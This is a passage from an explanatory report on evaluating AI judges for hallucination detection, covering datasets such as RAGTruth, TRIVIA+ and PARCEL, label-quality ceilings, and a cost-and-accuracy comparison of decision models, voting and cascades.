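The prompt therefore has to make clear which job the judge is doing. The judge prompt in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) does this well. It warns that the document's central claim may be deliberately false, then asks whether the summary represented the claim faithfully or changed, weakened, corrected or avoided it. A summary that quietly corrects a false claim fails, even though it is more accurate than its source. The GPT-4o results suggest that such a warning will help some judges but won't fully solve the problem.

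A company that runs a live product would still want to know that its policy page is out of date, but a judge that simply follows the page will never report this. One solution would be to give the judge a separate field for possible errors in the reference, which wouldn't affect its verdict on the answer. When GPT-4o rejected the claim about Bing Russell, it correctly identified a bad reference, but it could report the error only by failing an answer that matched the reference. A separate field might also make the main verdict more reliable, because the judge could record its objection there instead, though this would need testing with swapped references.

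## Judges tested on errors marked by people: FaithJudge, TRIVIA+ and PARCEL

In the swapped-answer experiment, the researchers created the conflicts themselves, so they knew the right verdict for every answer. For ordinary answers, people have to mark the hallucinations before researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with those marks, and people overlook some errors. Researchers can also alter a good claim, which takes less work and shows exactly where the error is, but a planted error may be easier to catch than one a generator makes by accident.

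### RAGTruth, the dataset many tests share

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely shared set of marked answers. It contains 17,790 answers from six models, which answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields highlighted every hallucinated passage in them and recorded whether it conflicted with the reference or had no basis in it, and whether the error was evident or subtle.

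One answer, for example, recommended a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The reference gave weeks 20 to 32 as the range for good pictures, but weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones, so the annotator marked an evident conflict. Niu and colleagues also count true facts as hallucinations if the reference doesn't contain them. They give these an extra tag so that researchers with a looser definition can leave them out.

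Two people marked each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The first two agreed on 91.8% of whole answers but only 78.8% of passages. People evidently find it easier to agree on whether an answer contains an error than on which words are wrong.

The models that generated the text date from 2023. In the question-answering part, their hallucination rates ranged from 4.4% of answers (GPT-4) to 51.2% (Llama-2-7B), according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), so most of the marked errors come from weak models that few people still use. Researchers keep using the dataset because they have few alternatives. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset, to the researchers' knowledge, with human marks detailed enough to test a detector token by token.

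The marks are also incomplete. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) presents a revised version that differs from the original in 1,546 cases. In 676 of these, the original annotators had found no hallucination. In one easily missed error, the source reported an illness among 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, and the answer said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Of the newly marked passages, 39% were generalisations that went beyond the source and 25% were errors of number or logic. Under the original marks, a judge that correctly flagged any of the 676 answers would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

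### FaithJudge: learning from other answers to the same source

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested existing detectors on four sets of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77.4%, where guessing would score 50%. On FaithBench, a set of 75 articles with ten summaries each, the best score was 68.8%, from OpenAI's o3-mini with the JSON prompt from FACTS Grounding. FaithBench is unusually hard because its makers chose articles on which earlier detectors often disagreed, so a detector should do better on ordinary articles.

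FaithJudge addresses this problem by giving the judge examples marked by people. Before judging a summary, the judge reads the article and nine other models' summaries of it, in which people have marked the hallucinated words and linked them to the relevant part of the source. In the returns example, the judge might first see an earlier reply in which a person had marked "return shipping is free" as unsupported. If the next reply contains "we cover the postage", the judge has already seen the same error in other words. The method probably works because different models tend to make similar mistakes about the same text.

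With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. The annotators had sorted the summaries into four groups, and the judge's verdicts on them were as follows.

| Annotators' label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 396 | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Benign hallucination | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent with the article | 203 | 27 | 176 |

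The 84.0% leaves out a fifth of the summaries because it covers only the first and last groups, where the miss rate is 19% and the false-alarm rate is 13%. A benign hallucination adds something that the article lacks but world knowledge supports. By the strict definition of grounded, it is still a hallucination, and counting it as one raises the miss rate to 26%. Counting it as acceptable leaves the miss rate at 19% but raises the false-alarm rate to 21%. When Tamber and colleagues counted both middle groups as hallucinated, the FACTS prompt scored 65.2% and FaithJudge 77.6%. The improvement therefore holds under either definition, although the final score is lower. On RAGTruth, FaithJudge's gain over the FACTS prompt was about 4 points for questions, 5 for summaries and 10 for descriptions of businesses.

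More marked examples mainly helped the judge catch more hallucinations, though they also led to slightly more false alarms. But people have to mark those examples for every source. Human checking cost Min and colleagues $4 per biography, and at that rate nine marked answers would cost $36 per source. The FaithJudge leaderboard needs this marking only once, because it has 511 fixed sources and can score any number of new generators on them. A live product that retrieves different passages for each question would have to pay people to check nine answers before the judge could check a tenth, so it would be simpler to have people check the tenth directly. The method could still suit a company whose customers keep asking about the same few pages.

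Another risk is that a new generator makes a mistake that none of the nine marked answers contains. The FaithBench results can't measure this risk well because the ten generators all date from about the same time.

### A leaderboard without marked answers

Most of the FaithJudge researchers worked at Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector called HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations. The company gains if customers believe that hallucinations remain common and that its tools can find them. To their credit, Tamber and colleagues reported that the open version of HHEM reached only 52.6% balanced accuracy when it judged whole FaithBench summaries. However, it was one of the detectors whose disagreements had decided which articles went into the set.

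They also compared rankings of the ten generators. Of the 45 possible pairs, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human labels, while Vectara's existing HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Vectara relaunched its main leaderboard around the release of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, and it still uses HHEM, in its commercial version. Models summarise more than 7,700 unpublished articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

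Vectara's new leaderboard uses HHEM rather than FaithJudge, probably because of the cost of human marking. At nine marked summaries per article, FaithJudge would need nearly 70,000 marked summaries to cover the new leaderboard's articles. The new leaderboard covers far more material, but Vectara's announcement does not give HHEM's error rates on it. At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. The stronger model may add more unsupported material to its summaries, and HHEM may also wrongly flag the way it writes. Only human marks on a sample of both models' summaries could settle the question.

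### TRIVIA+: a plain prompt against trained detectors

RAGTruth's references are short, averaging about 1,300 characters. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduces TRIVIA+, a dataset whose references average 9,300 characters and run as long as 94,000. It contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical papers, and 35% of the answers are hallucinated. To get that many hallucinations, the researchers picked questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the known correct one.

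Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence after two rounds of training. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more joined, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each of the remaining answers. An answer counts as hallucinated if the reference contradicts or doesn't mention even one of its sentences.

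The guidelines in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* are strict about specific people, dates and events. If an article mentions only "Docter" and the answer calls him Pete Docter, the chief creative officer of Pixar, annotators mark the sentence as not mentioned. But they may look up general terms.

Niu and colleagues had reported that a small model trained on RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B, beat a prompted GPT-4-turbo by 78.7 to 63.4 on F1. Over the whole test set, GPT-4-turbo missed only 2% of hallucinated answers, but more than half of its flags were wrong. TRIVIA+ repeated the comparison with a plainly prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a trained Mistral-7B. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of answers that were hallucinated, which is about 18% for RAGTruth's test questions and 35% for TRIVIA+.

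| Test answers | Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions, 2024 paper | GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 9% | 40% | 75% |
| RAGTruth questions, 2024 paper | Llama-2-13B, trained | 24% | 10% | 83% |
| RAGTruth questions, 2026 paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 14% | 21% | 83% |
| RAGTruth questions, 2026 paper | Mistral-7B, trained | 30% | 9% | 81% |
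| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 18% | 29% | 77% |
| TRIVIA+ | Mistral-7B, trained | 23% | 30% | 74% |

The prompted judge caught up mainly by raising half as many false alarms, which the researchers credit to better models and a more careful prompt. On RAGTruth, it still raises more false alarms than the trained detector, while the trained detector misses more hallucinations. The trained detector also has the higher F1, so a team that needs to avoid false alarms might prefer it. On TRIVIA+, the prompted judge had lower rates of both kinds of error, even though the researchers had used the test answers to choose the trained model's cut-off, which gave that model a small advantage. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, or having a tool rewrite it, didn't improve the judge's balanced accuracy.

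The trained Mistral-7B reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, against 0.825 for the prompted judge. GPT-3.5 had written HaluEval's hallucinations on request, so the trained model had presumably learned what deliberate hallucinations look like. That skill is of little use on real answers, where the same training method gave F1 scores below 0.7.

TRIVIA+ provides little evidence of how well judges catch claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. The prompted judge caught 83% of the answers with a contradicted claim and 74% of those with only unsupported claims. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 197 contradicted answers but only 27 unsupported ones. With so few unsupported answers, the gap could be chance.

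### Do long references cause more errors?

All the detectors had lower F1 scores on references of more than 5,000 characters. The prompted judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on references under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on the long ones, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50.

But F1 also falls when hallucinations become rarer, and in TRIVIA+ they make up 40% of the answers with short references and 28% of those with long ones. If *s* is the share of hallucinated answers, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

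$$F_1 = \frac{2s(1-m)}{s(2-m) + (1-s)f}$$

With the prompted judge's overall rates, *m* = 0.18 and *f* = 0.29, this gives 0.73 for short references and 0.64 for long ones. If the test answers have the same shares as the whole dataset, a judge with constant error rates would show almost exactly the reported drop, so the evidence that length affects the prompted judge is weak. For the trained model, the same calculation gives a fall from 0.70 to 0.61, much smaller than the actual one. Length probably did hurt that model, perhaps because the researchers had to leave the longest 16% of examples out of its training.

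### When the labels come from a similar judge

Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model label their test answers. TRIVIA+ measured how this affects the score of the few-shot judge, whose prompt includes three worked examples. The judge's accuracy was 73.8% against human labels and 93.0% against labels from the plain judge, which are right only 74.9% of the time. The two judges use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so they make many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake is scored as correct. Testing a judge this way measures how consistent the model is but gives very little information about how many hallucinations the judge misses.

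Wrong labels did less damage in training. They lowered the trained Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, depending on the kind of error. The paper's training results show no significant difference between random errors and errors concentrated on particular answers, although its introduction says the concentrated errors do significantly more harm.

### PARCEL: altered legal claims

Researchers can fill the gap that TRIVIA+ leaves by altering claims, because they then decide how many unsupported claims to include. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) did this with the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case shows, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense".

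PARCEL is a benchmark of 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. A language model wrote 849 supported notes about the decisions, using 180 real notes from briefs filed with the court only as examples of style. The model then altered its notes in seven ways. A quarter of the resulting claims are supported, half are refuted by the decision, and a quarter have no support in it. Seven models read the full decision and chose one of these three labels for each claim.

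| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Reversing the outcome, such as "affirmed" to "reversed" | Refuted | 96% |
| Swapping a name for another one in the decision | Refuted | 91% |
| Attributing the majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Adding a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | Not found | 81% |
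| Saying the court declined to address an argument it never discussed | Not found | 80% |
| Citing a relevant precedent that the decision never mentions | Not found | 72% |

Some of these errors, such as labelling an unsupported claim refuted, are harmless if the judge only has to flag bad claims. The models passed 15.4% of the unsupported claims and 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the supported claims. A model can reject a reversed outcome just by finding the sentence that gives the real one, but to reject an invented precedent it has to establish that the precedent appears nowhere in the decision, even though a relevant one sounds as though it should be there.

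The models differed widely. Llama 3.3 70B passed 49% of the unsupported claims, while Gemini 3 Flash passed under 4% of either kind. Gemini may have been checking claims it wrote itself, because it had also extracted the style examples from the briefs, and Demir and Canbaz name no other model as the writer of the claims.

Even the average miss rates are far below those of the judges on FaithBench or TRIVIA+. The models checked only one short claim at a time, and most were newer than the judges in those tests. Deliberate errors may also be easier to recognise, as the HaluEval result suggests. PARCEL is therefore better evidence about which errors are harder to detect than about how many a judge would miss in real legal work.

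Its labels come from how the claims were made, and some are open to dispute. One decision refers only to a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim describes the case as "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", which is what the violation means in plain English. The claim is labelled "not found", but models frequently chose "supported". Demir and Canbaz attribute this to stored knowledge overriding the text. The models did use stored knowledge, but many lawyers would accept the claim, and an annotator following the TRIVIA+ guidelines might have looked up the section and accepted it too.

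### A real citation for a claim that is too broad

A judge can also compare a claim correctly with the passage it cites and still pass bad advice, because the passage doesn't apply to the user's case. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An assistant says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), which does set a 30-day limit for appeals. But the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so someone reading the answer on day 40 would wrongly conclude that it was too late to appeal.

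If the reference section contains only paragraph (A), a judge will find the 30 days there and may well pass the answer. The same answer would be right if the opponent were a private company, so the judge needs the facts of the case as well as the text of the rule. It also needs the exception, which it can't apply if the search didn't retrieve it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that legal support always depends on such conditions, including the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the case and whether the source is binding. An answer that applies the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions can cite a real Supreme Court decision, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, that the court has since overruled. They propose seven labels for support, including "partial support", which means that the source establishes only a narrower claim, and "out of scope", which means that it doesn't apply to this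 place, date or type of case.

To try out the labels, they wrote three answers to each of six legal questions. One answer to each question stated a default rule or accepted the user's premise without qualification, and five of these six failed, although their sources were real and relevant. They designed the questions to produce this result, so it shows that the labels can separate a relevant source from a sufficient one, but not how often real systems confuse the two. Refusing to answer didn't solve the problem, because it withheld information that the sources supported. They estimate that labelling 250 questions this way would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

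### The highest score a judge can reach

A judge that made no mistakes would still lose points wherever the human label was wrong. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and a judge's true accuracy is *a*, then its measured accuracy is

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

as long as the label errors have nothing to do with the judge's own. With 15% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would score 85%. The TRIVIA+ researchers tried this by flipping 15% of their labels at random. The formula predicts that the plain judge's accuracy would fall from 74.9% to 67.4%, and it fell to 66.4%.

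How many labels are wrong to begin with is harder to know. After their training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time. If three such people made independent errors on a yes-or-no question, their majority would be right about

$$0.77^3 + 3 \times 0.77^2 \times 0.23 \approx 87\%$$

of the time, and a perfect judge would score 87%. The final labels may be better than that, since the researchers dropped the weakest annotators. But people also share mistakes. With independent errors, two annotators who agreed would have been right 92% of the time, and the measured figure was 89%. Where three people labelled the same item, their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.46).

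The judge's 74.9% is for whole answers, while the annotators' 77% is for single sentences, which are easier to get right, so the similar figures don't show that the judge is nearly as good as the annotators.

Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people can overlook the same detail, such as "100 passengers and 5 crew". When annotators miss hallucinations, a good judge appears to flag too many answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and people find 80 of them. A perfect judge flags all 100, but 20 of its flags count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 80%. Some of the false alarms in the FACTS Grounding tests, which also relied on human labels, may be real hallucinations that people missed.

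A judge that makes the same mistakes as the labellers can score above the ceiling, as the few-shot judge did with 93.0%. A score well above the labels' accuracy is therefore a reason to look for shared errors, particularly if a language model helped with the labelling.

Researchers could show the ceiling by keeping annotators' disagreements instead of settling each one by majority. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend this for unsettled law, where a forced consensus would hide a real dispute. A judge could then get one score on the answers where all annotators agreed and another on the rest. An option that takes less work is to have people recheck every answer on which the judge and the label differ. Rechecking only these answers favours the judge, because it corrects wrong labels that counted against the judge but not wrong labels that matched its verdicts. People would also have to recheck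 a random sample of the answers on which the judge and the label agree.

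## Six judges compared on five kinds of hallucination

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that judges text but doesn't write it. A user sends Jev a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers to call this a "decision model" and notes that TypeSafe charges only for input text. By late October, Perplexity, Liquid AI, Cloudflare and OpenAI had decision models too. A decision model can't quote the reference or explain its verdict, but it is fast. TypeSafe gives a typical response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026).

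*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, with five decision models: Jev, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each judge read the same 9,852 items and decided whether each one contained a particular kind of error. The whole run cost an estimated $30.80 with GPT-6 Sol, at an average of 2.1 seconds per call, and an estimated $0.21 with Decider, at 0.3 seconds per call.

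### Five kinds of error and the evidence for each

| Kind | Example from the test | Evidence the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | An answer says that 19 EU member states use the euro | Knowledge of the world |
| Invented fact | A list of great inventions includes the "chromoflare device" | Enough knowledge to tell that no such thing exists |
| Source conflict | An article reports three attackers killed, and the summary says four | The source document |
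| Self-contradiction | A text says a novel came from a promise to a dying man, then from a bet | The text itself |
| Broken instruction | The user asks for output without spaces and gets an ordinary sentence | The instruction |

Only source conflicts, which include claims the source doesn't support, are hallucinations in the sense used so far. For false and invented facts, the judge gets the question and the answer but no reference, so it must rely on its stored knowledge. Both that knowledge and the labels go out of date. The label on the euro example gives 20 as the right number, which has been wrong since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026. Invented facts are harder to define, and the category also covers overclaims, such as a disputed opinion presented as settled.

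The items come from six existing datasets. For source conflicts, Liu and colleagues used the 2,675 test answers in RAGTruth, a dataset of human-marked answers from 2023 models. Some of the other datasets contain planted errors. GPT-4o put a single factual error into each bad answer in HADTest, and ContraDoc has contradictions inserted into news stories, Wikipedia articles and fiction. A "clean" item is free of the error being tested for but may contain others.

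### Accuracy by kind

The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Kind | Jev | d1 | Clef | Decider | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 75.0 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.6 |
| Invented fact | 80.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 82.0 |
| Source conflict | 82.5 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
| Self-contradiction | 69.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 77.1 |
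| Broken instruction | 61.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 71.1 | 54.2 | 78.9 |

Decider is the cheapest of the six judges and the best decision model on four of the five kinds of hallucination. It ties with GPT-6 Sol on source conflicts but scores about 4 points lower on self-contradictions and 8 points lower on broken instructions.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found a similar divide when they compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. Jev came within about two points of Astra on tasks where a judge could reach a verdict directly from the text, including checking short answers against supplied evidence. It fell behind by 14 points on maths and 28 on logic puzzles, where the judge has to work something out. Finding a contradiction between two distant paragraphs, or checking an answer against a list of constraints, is probably more like the puzzles.

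The combined scores for false facts are inflated. Decider scored 65.2% on FAVABench and 76.8% on HADTest, but 78.9% on the two datasets together. GPT-6 Sol's combined score is also higher than its separate scores of 67.3% and 80.4%. Most of the answers with false facts come from FAVABench, where the judges flagged many answers, while most of the clean answers come from HADTest, where they flagged few. Merging the datasets therefore raises the score of a judge that flags more answers in FAVABench, even if it can't tell good answers from bad ones within either dataset.

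FAVABench consists of real answers by ChatGPT and Llama, and no judge scored above 67.3% on its false facts or 70.6% on its invented ones. Decider reached 94.8% on the planted inventions in HADTest. Li and colleagues tested Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 without a reference on 200 general chatbot answers, and the judges agreed with the human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, with an average confidence above 90%. On summaries with the source document supplied, agreement was about 69%. The two samples differ in other ways, so the reference may not explain the whole gap.

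### Equal scores from opposite mistakes

On source conflicts, three judges have almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.6%, but GPT-6 Sol misses few hallucinations and raises many false alarms, Decider does the reverse, and Jev is in between. The last three columns show what these error rates would produce in 1,000 answers, 50 of them hallucinated.

| Judge | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Caught, of 50 | Answers flagged | Flags that are right |
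|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 47 | 321 | 15% |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 40 | 177 | 22% |
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 34 | 65 | 53% |

GPT-6 Sol catches 13 more hallucinations than Decider at the price of 243 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra catch. That ratio follows directly from the tie. If two judges have the same balanced accuracy, the gap between their miss rates equals the gap between their false-alarm rates, here 25.6 points. With a share *s* of hallucinated answers, the exchange rate is then

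$$\frac{\text{extra false alarms}}{\text{extra hallucinations caught}} = \frac{1-s}{s} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19$$

In RAGTruth, where 35% of the answers are hallucinated, GPT-6 Sol raises fewer than two extra false alarms for each extra hallucination it catches. When only 5% of answers are hallucinated, it raises about 19, so a team that expects that rate should choose it only if missing a hallucination is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for drug doses, but it surely isn't for restaurant descriptions.

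The judge's fee matters little in this choice compared with the time needed to review its flags. Checking 1,000 answers against their sources cost about $4.10 with GPT-6 Sol and 3 cents with Decider. If a person spends two minutes on each flag, GPT-6 Sol's 256 extra flags take more than eight hours to review.

A team can also adjust this trade-off without switching models, because a decision model returns a probability and the team sets the threshold for flagging an item. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warn against using the usual threshold of 0.50 without checking it. In their example, a model scores every bad item 0.40 and every good one 0.10. It separates the two perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.50 it catches none of the bad items. Liu and colleagues used 0.50 throughout, so their table compares the judges without tuned thresholds. With a lower threshold,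 Decider would catch more hallucinations but raise more false alarms.

### The tie depends on who wrote the answers

The tie disappears when Liu and colleagues separate RAGTruth's answers by generator. On answers by the Llama-2 models, Decider scores 85% and GPT-6 Sol 78%. On the 891 answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the strongest generators in the set, GPT-6 Sol scores 80%, Jev 66% and Decider only 54%, little better than guessing. A balanced accuracy of 54% means the miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 92%. Decider raised only about 55 false alarms in the whole dataset, so misses must make up most of that 92%.

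The likely reason is that better generators make fewer and less obvious mistakes. Decider caught 96% of the answers in which people had marked three or more hallucinated passages, but only 57% of those with one. GPT-6 Sol caught 99% and 91%. When all the marked errors were subtle, Decider caught 42% of the answers and GPT-6 Sol caught 78%. The GPT models hallucinated less often than the other generators, so the scores on their answers are based on fewer bad answers. Even so, a 26-point gap gives anyone using a current generator a strong reason to distrust the tie.

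Decider's miss rate rises from 31.5% to more than 50% under the revised RAGTruth labels from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Of the 1,732 test answers originally labeled clean, 676 contain hallucinations according to the revised labels. Decider flagged only about 55 of the 1,732, so it missed at least 620 of those 676.

GPT-6 Sol flagged about 499 of the same 1,732 answers, and some of these apparent false alarms must be errors that the first annotators overlooked. Evidence from other judges is mixed on how many. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by GPT, Grok and Gemini judges and found none that was clearly a false alarm. However, their labels recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, so flagging any other error counted as a false alarm. *LEMON* (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B mark hallucinations in new RAGTruth-style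 answers, and researchers then checked 90 of those answers. Most of the marked passages were real hallucinations, but the judge's main fault was marking too much. GPT-6 Sol's true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 28.8%, though only a human review of the 499 answers could show by how much.

### How much the judge's confidence is worth

Every judge in the comparison also gave a probability for its verdict. A judge is well calibrated if these probabilities match its results, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

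$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \lvert \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 20 more at 60% confidence and gets 60% of those right. The first group is off by 15 points and the second is calibrated. Since the first group makes up 80% of the verdicts, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.

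GPT-6 Sol's calibration error was 0.157 and GPT-6 Luna's was 0.187, while the other four judges' ranged from 0.083 to 0.136. All six were overconfident on average. GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its verdicts at a confidence of 90% or more, and those verdicts contained 69% of its mistakes, so mistakes were less frequent there than at lower confidence. It is worth having a person recheck the verdicts below 90%, because they would find 31% of the mistakes by rereading 12% of the items, but they would miss the other 69%.

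GPT-6 Sol is not quite comparable with the other judges because it had to write down an estimate of its own certainty, while a decision model returns its probabilities directly.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. A judge that is always 20 points too confident can still be useful if it is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. Liu and colleagues measured this ranking ability as the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. The decision models scored between 0.67 and 0.73 on average, so their confidence is a moderate guide to which verdicts to doubt.

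A confidence threshold that works for one kind of error may fail for another. Across the decision models, the choice of dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. In an extreme case, GPT-6 Luna flagged 70% of the grounded answers on source conflicts and was right less than half the time at every confidence level from 55% to 95%.

Correcting the probabilities afterwards doesn't reliably help. Li and colleagues adjusted Jev's probabilities with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor. They fitted the factor on small samples from three tests. On new items from those tests, the correction improved the probabilities on one test and made them worse on the other two.

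### Voting, arbitration and cascades

Decision models cost so little that a team could run several and combine them. For each kind of error, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of combining the three decision models that had scored best on it.

In majority voting, all three models judge every item, and the verdict is the label that at least two choose. In arbitration, the two cheaper models judge first and the third only breaks ties. This always gives the same verdicts as voting, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree, but it costs about half as much. In a confidence cascade, the best model judges every item and passes on those it is least sure about. The second model decides these or passes them to the third.

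Voting beat the best single model by about a point on false and invented facts, but did worse on the other three kinds. The cascade did better. For the cascade results in the table, Liu and colleagues used four fifths of the data to choose what share of items to pass on, and tested that choice on the rest.

| Kind | Best decision model | Cascade | GPT-6 Sol | Cascade's cost, as a share of GPT-6 Sol's |
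|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 78.9 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 1.3% |
| Invented fact | 82.7 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 3.3% |
| Source conflict | 82.7 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 1.3% |
| Self-contradiction | 73.3 | 73.3 | 77.1 | 0.6% |
| Broken instruction | 71.1 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 1.6% |

Liu and colleagues highlight slightly higher figures than those in the table, but they chose the settings for them on the same items they scored. The cascade clearly beats GPT-6 Sol on invented facts and source conflicts by those figures. By the table's fairer figures, it leads on three kinds of hallucination, but each lead is small enough to be due to chance. Matching GPT-6 Sol at about a thirtieth of its cost or less would still be a good result.

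However, part of the gain may come from flagging more answers rather than from getting a second opinion. On source conflicts, Decider sent about a fifth of the answers to Jev, which flags more readily. Decider mainly errs by flagging too few answers, so sending its doubtful cases to a stricter judge has a similar effect to lowering its threshold. For a well-calibrated judge, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the share of hallucinated items, which is 0.35 in RAGTruth. The natural comparison would be Decider alone with a threshold of 0.35, which would need no extra model calls.

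### Why combining fails on contradictions and instructions

Voting works if the judges make their mistakes on different items. If three judges flag an item with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them flag it is

$$ab + ac + bc - 2abc$$

The three judges that voted on source conflicts, Decider, Jev and d1, caught 68.5%, 79.4% and about 59% of the hallucinated answers. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have caught 77% of these answers and wrongly flagged under 2% of the grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88%. The actual vote had a balanced accuracy below 82.7%, so the judges must have shared many of their mistakes.

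On self-contradictions, voting would not have helped even if the judges' errors had been independent. Decider missed about 47% of the contradictory texts, Jev 54% and GPT-6 Luna 58%. When most judges miss most of the errors, the majority often overrules a judge that caught one. By the same formula, the majority would miss 55% of the texts, more than Decider alone, and balanced accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 72%.

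A cascade avoids that problem but needs a second judge that succeeds where the first is unsure, and here all the judges did poorly on the same texts. When ContraDoc added a contradictory sentence to a text, Decider caught 91% of the cases. When ContraDoc rewrote an existing sentence instead, Decider caught 32%, Jev 29% and GPT-6 Luna 25%, and even GPT-6 Sol caught only 53%. With the best settings, the cascade for self-contradictions passed no texts to the second judge.

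On broken instructions in multi-turn conversations, the decision models all scored between 47% and 63%, close to guessing. Their confidence was also least informative on this kind of error, at 0.64 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that weak confidence also explains the failure on self-contradictions. That seems doubtful, because confidence was equally informative (0.70) on self-contradictions and on false facts, where the cascade gained almost three points.

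### When a second judge adds nothing

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined whether different judges err on the same items. They had Jev, Decider and three language models rate essays, dialogues and chatbot replies, and compared the ratings with human ones. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong rating in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On Decider's most confident errors, they gave the same wrong rating in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 48%.

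A cascade can't correct these mistakes, because a confident first judge never passes the items on. Asking a second judge about every item wouldn't help much either if it gives the same wrong answers. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated cascades from each decision model to a language model, with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With the cheaper language models, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, though many saved more than half the cost.

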